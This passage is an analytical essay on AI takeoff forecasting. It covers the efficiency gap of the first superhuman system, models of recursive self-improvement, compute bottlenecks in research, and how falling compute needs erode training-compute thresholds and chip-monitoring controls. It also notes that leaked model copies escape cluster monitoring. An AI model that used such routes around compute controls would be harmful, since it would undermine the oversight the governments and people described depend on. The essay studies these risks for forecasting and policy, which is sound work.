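He added that things are easier to improve when nobody has spent much money on them. Progress in Go sped up when the work passed from individual programmers to a large team at DeepMind. He expected general AI to attract so much money that only a shortage of skilled people would limit the research, which would leave far fewer neglected opportunities.

Christiano's argument doesn't imply that the first superhuman system will be efficient. He wrote that if general ability is very useful, designers would accept higher costs or lower speed to get it sooner. He also told Yudkowsky that almost any task takes a lot of compute when people can first do it, and less later. That is close to the claim that the first systems will be inefficient, but he disputes that the improvement will come suddenly.

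A different 2018 remark by Christiano suggests that the gap is small. He thought that 20 good graduate students from 1990, given the hardware, data and ordinary software of 2017, could plausibly have come close to that year's best AI results within three years. If 60 person-years can replace 27 years of research, good methods are fairly easy to find once the hardware exists.

### Help from weaker AI

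Weaker AI systems will also help with research before the first superhuman one arrives. Davidson and Houlden's range of 6 to 16 OOMs leaves out the 3 OOMs that they expect people and weaker AI to gain first. If those are the easiest gains, each remaining OOM will take more work.

Faster research before the first superhuman system reduces its efficiency gap by less than one might expect, because it also makes the system arrive sooner. Suppose the best known method needs 4 orders of magnitude (OOMs) more compute than the largest machine can supply. Each year, the largest machine grows by half an OOM and better methods cut the requirement by half an OOM. After four years the largest machine can supply enough compute, and better methods have closed only 2 of the 4 OOMs.

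Now suppose AI tools double the rate at which methods improve. The largest machine then meets the requirement after two years and eight months, and methods cover 2.7 OOMs of the distance. The first system arrives sixteen months earlier, but its gap is only 0.7 OOMs smaller. In general, if hardware grows by h OOMs a year and methods improve by a, methods cover a fraction a / (a + h) of the distance. However fast steady progress becomes, it can't shrink the gap by more than 2 OOMs in this example, because a superhuman system becomes possible as soon as the requirement falls to the size of today's largest machine, and any further gains come after the first system exists.

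### Known waste and undiscovered savings

Competition works on only part of the efficiency gap. With C_known as the compute that the best method known to anyone would need, the gap splits in two:

log₁₀(C_first / C_best) = log₁₀(C_first / C_known) + log₁₀(C_known / C_best).

The term with C_first and C_known measures waste that somebody already knows how to remove, and the term with C_known and C_best measures the saving from ideas nobody has had yet. A company can hire engineers to remove known waste and be fairly sure of a result. It can also pay people to look for new ideas, but it can't know whether they will find any, and rivals may copy whatever they find.

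Developers seem to have removed much of the known waste in language models. According to a commenter on Steven Byrnes's essay *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, several large training runs from 2022 to 2025 achieved between 38% and 55% of their chips' peak speed. A run at 40% could go at most 2.5 times faster on the same chips, so perfect engineering would save only 0.4 OOMs of chip time and no FLOP. Byrnes estimates that improvements to the learning algorithm itself, excluding the transformer and the better balance of model size and data, have added up to less than a tenfold gain since 2018. The commenter thought this was too low, because the field had produced more than 40 innovations and one of them, a training method called Muon, roughly doubled efficiency by itself.

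Byrnes checked his view against nanochat, a small model by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. OpenAI spent roughly $43,000 to train GPT-2 in 2019, and nanochat matches it for $73, about 600 times less. Byrnes suggests that cheaper hardware could account for a factor of 6, better training text for 8, better learning algorithms for 5, and better use of the chips for 2.5. If so, software and data together cut the cost by 2 OOMs in seven years, of which learning algorithms account for only 0.7. He estimated this split quickly and says he has no experience training language models, so it is a plausible guess.

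Competition doesn't remove inefficiency from every company, even when better methods are known. According to a critic of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, people widely believe that xAI's Grok 3 and Meta's Llama 3.1-405B used a great deal of compute to make up for poor algorithms. A rich company can reach the frontier this way while rivals with better methods are still raising money. If such a company builds the first superhuman system, some of the gap between its algorithms and optimal ones will disappear as soon as a more skilful rival copies the result.

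Some waste also lasts because finding it is expensive. Byrnes gives two likely reasons why developers took two years to correct the balance between model size and training text: the mistake cost little until training runs became very large, and finding it took a series of large runs. The first superhuman system will probably be among the largest ever trained, so its developers may make similar mistakes that no smaller run could have revealed.

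### Could a whole field miss a better method?

Yudkowsky replied to Christiano that a slightly worse version often exists but achieves almost nothing. In a nuclear reactor, each generation of neutrons produces the next, and the reaction grows or dies out depending on whether the multiplication factor is above or below 1. After 10,000 generations, a factor of 1.001 turns one neutron into about 22,000, while a factor of 0.999 leaves less than a ten-thousandth of one on average. Yudkowsky also asked where to find the cryptocurrency that had 95% of Bitcoin's ideas a year earlier and a tenth of its transactions.

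These examples show that a small technical difference can have a large effect, but not that anyone will find a far more efficient way to reach the same ability. In *Foom & Doom 1* (June 2025), Byrnes argues directly that someone will. He believes language models will never be able to found a company and grow it to $1 billion a year in revenue without human help. He expects AI that can do so to use a different kind of learning algorithm, similar to the one in the human cortex, the brain's outer layer. The cortex consists of about 100 million repeating units with roughly six layers each, and Byrnes thinks they all run more or less the same algorithm, starting from random settings. Nobody understands that algorithm, despite decades of work.

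Byrnes guesses that human-level AI of this kind could be trained from scratch, and then run at human speed, on something like one gaming graphics card. This follows from his low estimate, described earlier, of the brain's computation. He thinks training would take 1,000 times less compute than developers were using for language models in 2022. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so the new method would need about 2 × 10²². Ten H100s at full speed could do that in 12 days, which matches the couple of weeks he expects training to take. A gaming card performing 8 × 10¹³ FLOP/s would take almost eight years. Byrnes says "many months", so he must be assuming less total compute or a faster way of using the card.

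If Byrnes is right about the new method but the first superhuman system still needed 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP of training, its training efficiency gap would be 5.4 OOMs. Byrnes instead expects the first superhuman AI to use the new method already and to need very little hardware. He thinks researchers will have made the easy efficiency gains while the method still looked unimportant. His forecast implies that language models are far from the best achievable, but doesn't settle whether the first superhuman system will be.

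### Why nobody has found it yet

The obvious objection is that if a much more powerful method existed, someone would have found it already. Byrnes calls this a classic Christiano-style rebuttal. He concedes that very profitable technologies rarely appear suddenly when people could have invented them many years earlier. His counterexamples are wheels on suitcases, Bitcoin, the "torpedo" baseball bat of 2025, and arguably the nuclear chain reaction.

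The bat and the suitcase are weak evidence, because nobody was spending billions of dollars a year to improve either, and Christiano's argument allows for late discoveries in neglected fields. The nuclear chain reaction is a better example. Nobody could have built a reactor decades earlier, because physicists didn't yet understand the nucleus, and Byrnes suggests that a similar gap in understanding may be holding back AI.

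He also mentions the Riemann hypothesis, an unsolved problem that carries a $1 million prize. Mathematicians have worked on it for generations without success, yet the proof might be short. Statisticians were confused about cause and effect for decades before Judea Pearl and others worked out a simple framework for it. These cases show that a simple idea can be very hard to find. But Byrnes considers the cortex itself the best evidence, since it proves that at least one important learning algorithm remains undiscovered.

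The low cost of Byrnes's proposed method makes the objection harder to answer. A commenter on the essay estimated that 3 × 10²³ FLOP, roughly a human lifetime's worth, costs about $200,000 today and will cost $30,000 in five years. At today's price, the 2 × 10²² FLOP Byrnes proposes would cost about $13,000. If prices fell at the same rate in the past, it would have cost about $90,000 five years ago, which many university groups could have afforded. So a shortage of compute can't explain why nobody has succeeded, and the missing idea must be hard to find. If the method needed a hundred times more compute, the lack of success would be easier to explain, because few groups could have tried it until recently.

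Competition may also direct the search to the wrong place. Byrnes points out that a new approach will struggle to attract money or attention until it can do something that language models can't. For a company in a close race, improving a working method by 10% is less risky than spending years on one that doesn't work. Thousands of people can then study one method thoroughly and hardly look at others. It is unclear how far this has happened in AI, since universities and smaller companies continue to do other kinds of research.

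### Objections to a sudden new method

Ryan Greenblatt wrote the most substantial criticism of Byrnes's forecast. He expects people to build a weaker, less efficient version of any new method first, and probably to combine it with language models, so the new method would join the existing trend instead of suddenly replacing it. He also thinks a method with a simple core idea can be slow to develop, since a 30-page guide could explain the core of modern language models, but reaching today's models took many years.

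Greenblatt is Byrnes's main critic, but his own forecast supports the claim about inefficient first systems more directly than Byrnes does. He thinks that more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming card, someone will use a much larger cluster to train a system that automates big parts of AI research. He imagines that early systems will need 1,000 times the compute of a human lifetime to match top experts, and that later ones will slowly approach the brain's efficiency. That would put the early systems at least 3 orders of magnitude from the best achievable efficiency.

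Another commenter argued that evolution can keep a change only if it helps at once, or at least does little harm, so the brain's algorithm should consist of many parts that are each useful alone. If there are 20 such parts, engineers who have found only some might get an AI that is "incredibly expensive", or one that matches an unskilled worker. The commenter admitted that one part could still provide most of the benefit. Someone else replied that inventors had developed the steam engine in steps, but a person copying a finished engine piece by piece might have nothing that works until the last piece is in place.

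Byrnes answered that half-finished versions will exist but won't impress anyone, because language models will still do better. He estimates that 0 to 30 person-years of work will remain after the method first looks impressive. This depends on his doubtful assumption that the parts of the brain's algorithm are of little use to language models. If adding one part to an existing model makes a better product, developers will add it as soon as they find it.

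A third critic noted that several alternatives to the transformer, such as Mamba and xLSTM, match it without clearly beating it. The critic concluded that these designs share a bottleneck and that most further gains will come from scale. This evidence also fits Byrnes's view, because the alternatives all learn mainly by predicting text. They may have reached the limit of that approach rather than of all learning algorithms.

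### Near the best known method, far from the best possible

Byrnes describes a long-running dispute between two schools. One, which he loosely associates with Christiano, holds that people working on a machine-learning problem quickly get close to the most efficient solution their data and hardware allow. The other holds that there is a long tail of improvements, worth orders of magnitude in total, which take thousands of person-years to find. Byrnes mostly sides with the first school, but he makes an exception for hard-to-find changes of approach, and he notes that Christiano doesn't make this exception.

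With that exception, the economic objection and the claim of a large gap can both be true. Suppose the data-centre system uses 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP for training, the best method known to anyone would need half as much, and an undiscovered method would need 2 × 10²² FLOP. Switching to the best known method would save 0.3 OOMs of compute, and the undiscovered method would save a further 5.1. An economist inspecting the company would find it well run, with almost no money to save, even though the system was more than 5 OOMs from the best achievable.

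Competition therefore gives good reason to expect that known methods could improve the first superhuman system's efficiency only modestly, perhaps by less than a factor of 10 if a leading company builds it. It is much weaker evidence about undiscovered methods, because even a long, well-funded search can miss them.

### Steady decline or sudden drop

The two sides disagree about what will happen in the months after the first superhuman system. In another discussion with Yudkowsky, Christiano predicted that when AI takes over AI research, it will at first improve AI on the same timescale as people did just before. He expected AI to take about a year to become "twice as impactful" at first, with each later doubling coming faster. On this view, the compute needed for a given ability should keep falling at about its previous rate, then gradually fall faster. If someone finds a method like the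 one Byrnes describes, the compute needed should fall by several OOMs at once.

The table applies some of the measured rates of decline given earlier to a first system that needs 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP of training.

| What happens in the following year | Training compute needed at the end (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| Steady fall, 3 times a year | 1.7 × 10²⁷ |
| Steady fall, 10 times a year | 5 × 10²⁶ |
| Steady fall, 60 times a year | 8 × 10²⁵ |
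| Someone finds Byrnes's method | 2 × 10²² |

A small, quick drop in the compute needed wouldn't show whether competition had already removed the inefficiency. OpenAI cut the compute for its Dota program fivefold in only three months, without a new kind of algorithm. By contrast, a thousandfold drop within six months would far exceed even the fastest measured trend, which is a drop of about eightfold in that time.

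So far, the observations fit the steady view better. In 2021, Christiano proposed measuring AI progress by how fast the compute needed for a given task falls. Yudkowsky thought this would be interesting but not obviously relevant to anything important. Measurements since then show that compute falling rapidly, but with no confirmed drop of several orders of magnitude within months. Even the transformer, the largest single advance in Gundlach and colleagues' reconstruction, brought most of its savings gradually, as training runs grew.

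Measures of ability show a similar pattern. The highest score on Epoch AI's index of AI capabilities rose from 144.6 in March 2025 to 158.6 in March 2026, in eight steps. The largest step was 2.8 points, or a little over two months of progress at the year's average rate. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of faster progress on three of four measures, and attributed it to models that reason before they answer. This new idea sped up progress without causing a sudden jump.

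All of these observations come from neural networks of a kind that people already knew how to build, and the recent ones come from language models. They are good evidence about how language models improve, but much weaker evidence about an entirely different method, which would not affect these trends until someone had made it work. Forethought also thinks that the dependence of past gains on scale is weak evidence against extrapolating from those gains.

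AI's economic impact is another test. In *paulfchristiano's shortform*, Christiano suggests that people who expect a fast takeoff should expect general AI to have an economic impact of between $10 million and $10 trillion beforehand. The low end corresponds to ten people in a basement, and the high end is just short of what he expects himself. If someone spreads their expectations evenly over those six orders of magnitude, each tenfold increase in impact without a takeoff rules out another sixth of the original range. Byrnes can reply that money earned by language models doesn't count, because he expects the dangerous system to use another method and earn almost nothing before it becomes superhuman.

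## If the gap is large, how quickly could it close, and what would follow?

The time needed to close the efficiency gap depends on the pace of research as well as the size of the gap. Closing a gap of six orders of magnitude would take more than twelve years if methods improved threefold a year, but only two if AI systems took over the research and methods improved a thousandfold a year. In chess, programmers took about twenty years to close a gap of three to five orders of magnitude. A forecast of very fast progress therefore needs both a large gap and a reason for research to speed up.

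### Why research might speed itself up

The usual reason for expecting the gap to close quickly is that better AI can do more AI research. In their 2025 Forethought paper on the software intelligence explosion, Eth and Davidson use a toy example to show how this feedback can grow or fade. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and the first two papers make AI twice as efficient. After two months, the same hardware can run two researchers. If the next doubling of efficiency takes six papers, they need three months. If the one after that takes 18, the four researchers then running need four and a half months. Each doubling takes longer than the last, so progress fades.

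But suppose the second doubling takes only three papers. The two researchers then finish in a month and a half. If every doubling takes 1.5 times as many papers as the one before, it takes three-quarters as long, and the total time stays under eight months however many doublings there are. Efficiency would become infinite by then, so a realistic version needs a limit on efficiency.

The outcome depends on r, the number of times software efficiency doubles whenever the total research done so far doubles. Progress speeds up if r is above 1 (about 1.7 in the example) and slows down if r is below 1 (about 0.6). Epoch AI's central estimates of r are 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming (a way of finding the best plan under fixed constraints) and 1.4 for image recognition. If the chess estimate is right, progress in closing the large gap in chess would have slowed over time even with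 automated researchers.

Software can improve quickly even if each doubling takes longer than the last. Eth and Davidson describe a case in which r is 0.7 and software doubles in the first month. The next four doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so software improves about 30-fold in under a year. Their best guess for r with hardware held constant is 0.5 to 2, so progress could either speed up or slow down.

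### The growth model step by step

Davidson and Houlden turned this reasoning into a simulation, Forethought's growth model. It starts when AI has replaced every human researcher at a company, and it holds the company's compute constant from then on. "Software" means everything that improves AI apart from more compute, and it doubles when an improvement helps as much as running twice as many copies of the AI.

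The growth rate of software is proportional to S^(λα − β), where S is the level of software. Better software supplies more research labour, and α is the share of software progress that comes from labour rather than experiments. λ accounts for the penalty for working in parallel, since ten researchers don't have ten times as many useful ideas as one. β measures how much harder improvements become to find as software gets better. The median values are 0.5 for α, 0.6 for λ and 0.25 for β. The exponent is then 0.3 − 0.25, or 0.05, so progress speeds up very slightly as software improves.

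Davidson and Houlden write p for λα and r for λα/β. Each doubling time follows from the last:

T_next = T × 2^(p(1/r − 1)).

In the median case p is 0.3, so suddenly doubling the number of researchers would speed up progress by about 23%. The median r is 1.2.

The formula also needs a starting speed. Davidson and Houlden assume that software has recently doubled every three months, and they estimated in several ways how much faster automated researchers would make this. Answers from five AI researchers imply a tenfold speed-up. The equations give 15-fold, because having 30 times as many researchers multiplies the pace by 2.8 and having them think 30 times as fast multiplies it by 5.5. Davidson and Houlden settled on a range of 2 to 32 with a median of 8, partly because weaker AI will already have made some of the easiest improvements.

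An eightfold speed-up cuts a three-month doubling time to 11.4 days. The formula then multiplies that time by 2^(−0.05), or 0.966, so the next doubling takes 11.0 days. At that rate, the pace of progress would double only once every 20 doublings of software.

Even this slow acceleration ends, because r falls by a constant amount with every doubling and reaches zero at the effective limit. Davidson and Houlden put that limit 6 to 16 OOMs away. They treat this as 6 to 16 years of progress, because effective compute has recently grown tenfold a year. In the median case, r drops below 1 after 1.8 OOMs, a sixth of the way to the limit.

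The table shows the first year of the median case. Davidson and Houlden assume that software supplied half of recent AI progress, so matching one year of overall progress with software alone takes eight doublings instead of four. A limit that is 11 years of overall progress away is therefore 88 doublings away.

| Doublings completed | Day | r | Length of next doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.20 | 11.4 days |
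| 1 | 11 | 1.19 | 11.0 days |
| 15 | 144 | 1.00 | 8.6 days |
| 29 | 275 | 0.80 | 11.7 days |
| 35 | 357 | 0.72 | 17.0 days |

In the median case, progress is fastest after about five months, when it is only a third faster than on the first day. The year brings about 4.4 years' worth of AI progress, nearly all of it because of the initial eightfold jump, so the feedback loop mostly keeps progress from slowing down too soon.

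Davidson and Houlden ran the model many times with inputs drawn from their ranges. They found about a 60% chance of at least three years of progress within one year, and about a 20% chance of at least ten. The chance of three years of progress within four months was about 40%. They call the exercise a back-of-the-envelope calculation and ask readers not to put much faith in the specific numbers.

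### How much the distance to the limit matters

The next table uses the same formula and conversion to show how many years of progress fit into the first year. Only the starting value of r and the distance to the limit change.

| r at the start | Limit 6 OOMs away | Limit 11 OOMs away | Limit 16 OOMs away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1.4 years | 1.5 years | 1.5 years |
| 1.2 | 3.4 years | 4.4 years | 5.2 years |
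| 2.4 | 5.8 years | 10.3 years | 14.7 years |

When r starts at 0.6, research slows down so soon that the limit hardly matters. When r starts at 2.4, software covers more than 90% of the distance to the limit within the year, so that distance largely determines the result. A very large gap would therefore bring very fast progress only if the returns to research were also high. Davidson and Houlden similarly think that making ten years of progress in one would require a limit more than 10 OOMs away and good returns until software is close to it. Making thirty years of progress in one would require about 30 OOMs, or a completely new approach to AI.

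Davidson and Houlden reached their median r of 1.2 by adjusting Epoch AI's figure of 1.4 for image recognition. They doubled it because more efficient training also makes AI more capable, then raised it to about 4 for improvements made after the main training. They lowered it to 3 because compute for experiments would stop growing, to 1.7 because researchers would have no new scale of hardware to explore, and to 1.2 for the progress made before the simulation begins. They doubled r for greater capability, although small experiments had suggested multiplying it by 1.7. Using that multiplier would make the final r about 1.0, the line between speeding up and slowing down.

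The steady fall in r is also a guess. Davidson and Houlden say it "could easily be very wrong in either direction", because returns might collapse while software is still far from the limit, or hold up until it is within one OOM. In a version of the model that starts several years earlier, the chance of ten years of progress in one year rises to about 30%, probably because that version has higher returns and a limit 3 OOMs further away.

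### Do experiments hold research back?

In the growth model, extra thinking can compensate considerably for a lack of experiments. Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett doubt this in Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*. They think insight and experimental data are probably complements, so a company with vastly more researchers but the same computers would soon be limited by how many experiments it could run. As evidence, they note that among the kinds of software they compared, AI has had both the fastest growth in experimental compute and the fastest software progress, each now three- to fourfold a year.

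Economists measure how well one input can replace another by the elasticity of substitution, σ. A standard formula for research effort R, with equal weight on compute for experiments (K) and labour (L), is

R = [½ K^((σ−1)/σ) + ½ L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1)).

In Davidson and Houlden's model, automated researchers supply 900 times as much labour as the humans they replace. The table shows how this changes research effort if labour and compute both start at 1 and compute stays at 1.

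| σ | Research effort with 900 times the labour |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 0.7 | 4.5 |
| 1 (the growth model) | 30 |
| 2.58 | about 300 |

If σ is 0.7, even unlimited labour raises research effort only about fivefold. Erdil and Barnett take this value from a study of labour and machinery in American manufacturing, and they say it would make a software explosion stall before efficiency had improved tenfold. They acknowledge that nobody has a good estimate of σ for AI research, which could be unusual, so their argument is only a reason for caution about the growth model.

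Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated σ from the spending of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages in those years, and the companies bought so much more of it that the share of spending on wages fell. Economists expect this when compute can replace labour, and the resulting estimate of σ was 2.58.

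Counting experiments close to the size of the leading models, instead of raw compute, reversed the result. Leading models grew so quickly that the price of such an experiment rose faster than wages, and the estimate of σ was −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The same 27 data points therefore fit either the top row of the table or the bottom one, depending on whether researchers need to run experiments at nearly full size.

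The data are also poor. Whitfill and Wu assumed that every company always used a third as much compute for research as for training, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), which Whitfill and Wu co-wrote, cites an estimate that experiments took 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute that year. Using the wrong ratio would matter little if the true ratio had stayed constant, but it could badly distort the second result if the true ratio had changed.

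Eth and Davidson respond to the bottleneck argument by saying that more efficient algorithms let each experiment use less compute. If a laptop could train a model like GPT-3, every researcher with a laptop could run experiments of that size. But the leading models also grow when algorithms improve, so Whitfill and Wu's count of near-frontier experiments stays the same. Eth and Davidson also point out that OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the compute. Small models can be used this way to extend a known trend, but they are less help in finding innovations like the transformer, which has little advantage on small machines.

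Another approach is to measure how much compute past discoveries took. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogues 36 innovations used in two leading open models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and adds up the compute used for the experiments in each original paper. (This is Peter Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, not Erdil's co-author.) About half of the innovations would have been possible if nobody could use more compute than OpenAI used to train GPT-2, or more than eight H100 chips at a time. All the experiments in the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, which one H100 at full speed could perform in under six hours.

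These figures understate the compute companies used, because they leave out failed experiments and often the later tests that showed an idea still worked at a larger scale. But researchers with less compute might have managed with smaller experiments. Barnett also found that the compute behind a new innovation was growing about 2.5-fold a year. If that continues, the typical innovation in 2028, excluding those that need almost no computation, will take 10²⁴ FLOP. Colossus at full speed could perform that in about half an hour, so a data centre of its size could test dozens of such ideas a day, although the largest tests would still take much longer.

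New models also take months to train, and further thinking can't shorten a training run already under way. But companies can use part of each efficiency gain to shorten the next run. Eth and Davidson give the example of a company splitting a 30-fold gain between training three times faster and using ten times the effective compute. When Davidson and Houlden added this trade-off to their model, the results barely changed.

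### Is the feedback loop already strong enough?

In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues tried to calculate whether AI was already improving itself fast enough for progress to accelerate without more people or more computers. They multiplied three quantities: how much efficiency improves with research effort, how much research effort rises with AI's capabilities, and how much capabilities rise with efficiency. Progress accelerates on its own if the product is above 1.

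One analysis measured AI capability with Epoch AI's index. For progress to sustain its own acceleration, each one-point rise in the index would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive. Using engineers' reports of how much AI helps them, the analysis estimated that the actual gain had been about 9% per point since companies introduced coding agents. This feedback loop was therefore about 0.6 times as strong as it needed to be, though it seemed to be getting stronger. The analysis calls its estimate rough, and engineers may misjudge their own productivity.

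By the same equations, if the loop's strength stayed at 0.6, progress would still eventually settle at 1/(1 − 0.6), or 2.5, times the pace it would have had without the loop. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) presents another model of the same feedback and reaches a related conclusion. Progress can be rapid without amplifying itself, and it can start to amplify itself before anyone sees it speed up, so the pace of progress alone is a poor warning sign.

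Cunningham and colleagues also explain why a burst of fast progress might stop early. The part of a system that improves least limits the whole. AI will probably help most where improvements take little compute to check, such as in code that makes better use of the chips, but little waste seems to remain there. Any large remaining gains are more likely to be in new network designs and learning methods, which take much more compute to test.

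The need for human work can slow the loop in a similar way. In Tadepalli's model, AI research consists of many necessary tasks, some of which still need people. More efficient AI provides more labour for the tasks it can already do, while more capable AI reduces the number that need people. Adding copies of an equally capable AI researcher therefore helps less and less until AI can do the remaining tasks too. The model doesn't cover shortages of compute for training or experiments, which could stop an explosion even after AI had learned to do every task.

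### What happens to limits on training compute?

Many proposals for governing AI use training compute to decide which models need attention. Under the European Union's 2024 AI Act, for instance, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP is presumed to pose systemic risk, and its developer has extra duties. As methods improve, models need less compute to reach a given ability, so a fixed threshold covers fewer of the models with that ability each year.

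Suppose a dangerous system first needs 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP to train, the total for 100 days on Colossus. The table shows how long the requirement would take to fall below 10²⁵ FLOP, and then to the amount eight H100s could perform in a year at full speed.

| Fall in required compute per year | Below 10²⁵ FLOP | Within a year's work for eight H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 5.7 years | 8.4 years |
| 10 times | 2.7 years | 4.0 years |
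| 60 times | 1.5 years | 2.2 years |

These dates assume the gap is large enough for the training compute requirement to keep falling. If the system's training is only 2 OOMs from the best achievable, the requirement never falls below 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and the system always stays above the threshold. Eight chips would be enough only if the gap were at least 4 OOMs.

*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) applies this reasoning to a much stricter system of control than the European one. Governments would ban training above a set amount of compute, move all large groups of AI chips into monitored data centres and check that nobody used them for banned training. This works only if dangerous models need large clusters and models below the limit are safe. Better algorithms undermine both conditions, and Barnett classes algorithmic progress as almost impossible to reverse, because nobody can make people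 forget a method. Governments could keep lowering the limit and monitoring smaller clusters, but if one consumer graphics card were enough to train a dangerous model, he thinks controlling compute would probably become infeasible.

He concludes that governments would also have to restrict research into better algorithms if they wanted to hold AI back for more than a few months. His 2025 catalogue supports this, since so many past innovations took little compute that limits on hardware alone probably wouldn't have slowed progress dramatically. Whether researchers need near-frontier experiments is disputed. If they do, a limit on large training runs would also slow the discovery of better algorithms, and the threshold would stay effective for longer. The limit would do little to slow discovery if labour can easily replace experiments.

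There is a good case that compute thresholds will remain useful. The company with the largest cluster can also use every published improvement, so the most capable models will probably still need the most compute. Barnett himself writes that a leading model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train, and that most of the world's AI computing power is in relatively few large data centres. A threshold that rises with the size of the largest training runs would still identify the most advanced developers.

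How well that protects people depends on whether the danger comes from being the most capable model or from reaching a fixed level of ability. A model that can help someone build a biological weapon can still do so just as well after better models appear, unless defences have improved. Each year, more people could train such a model below the threshold.

People who want to use a dangerous model may not need to train one. A model that took 100,000 chips to train can run on a few, and Barnett puts the largest open models at about one terabyte, small enough to fit on an ordinary hard drive. Monitoring the largest clusters can stop people from training a successor there, but not from running a leaked copy.
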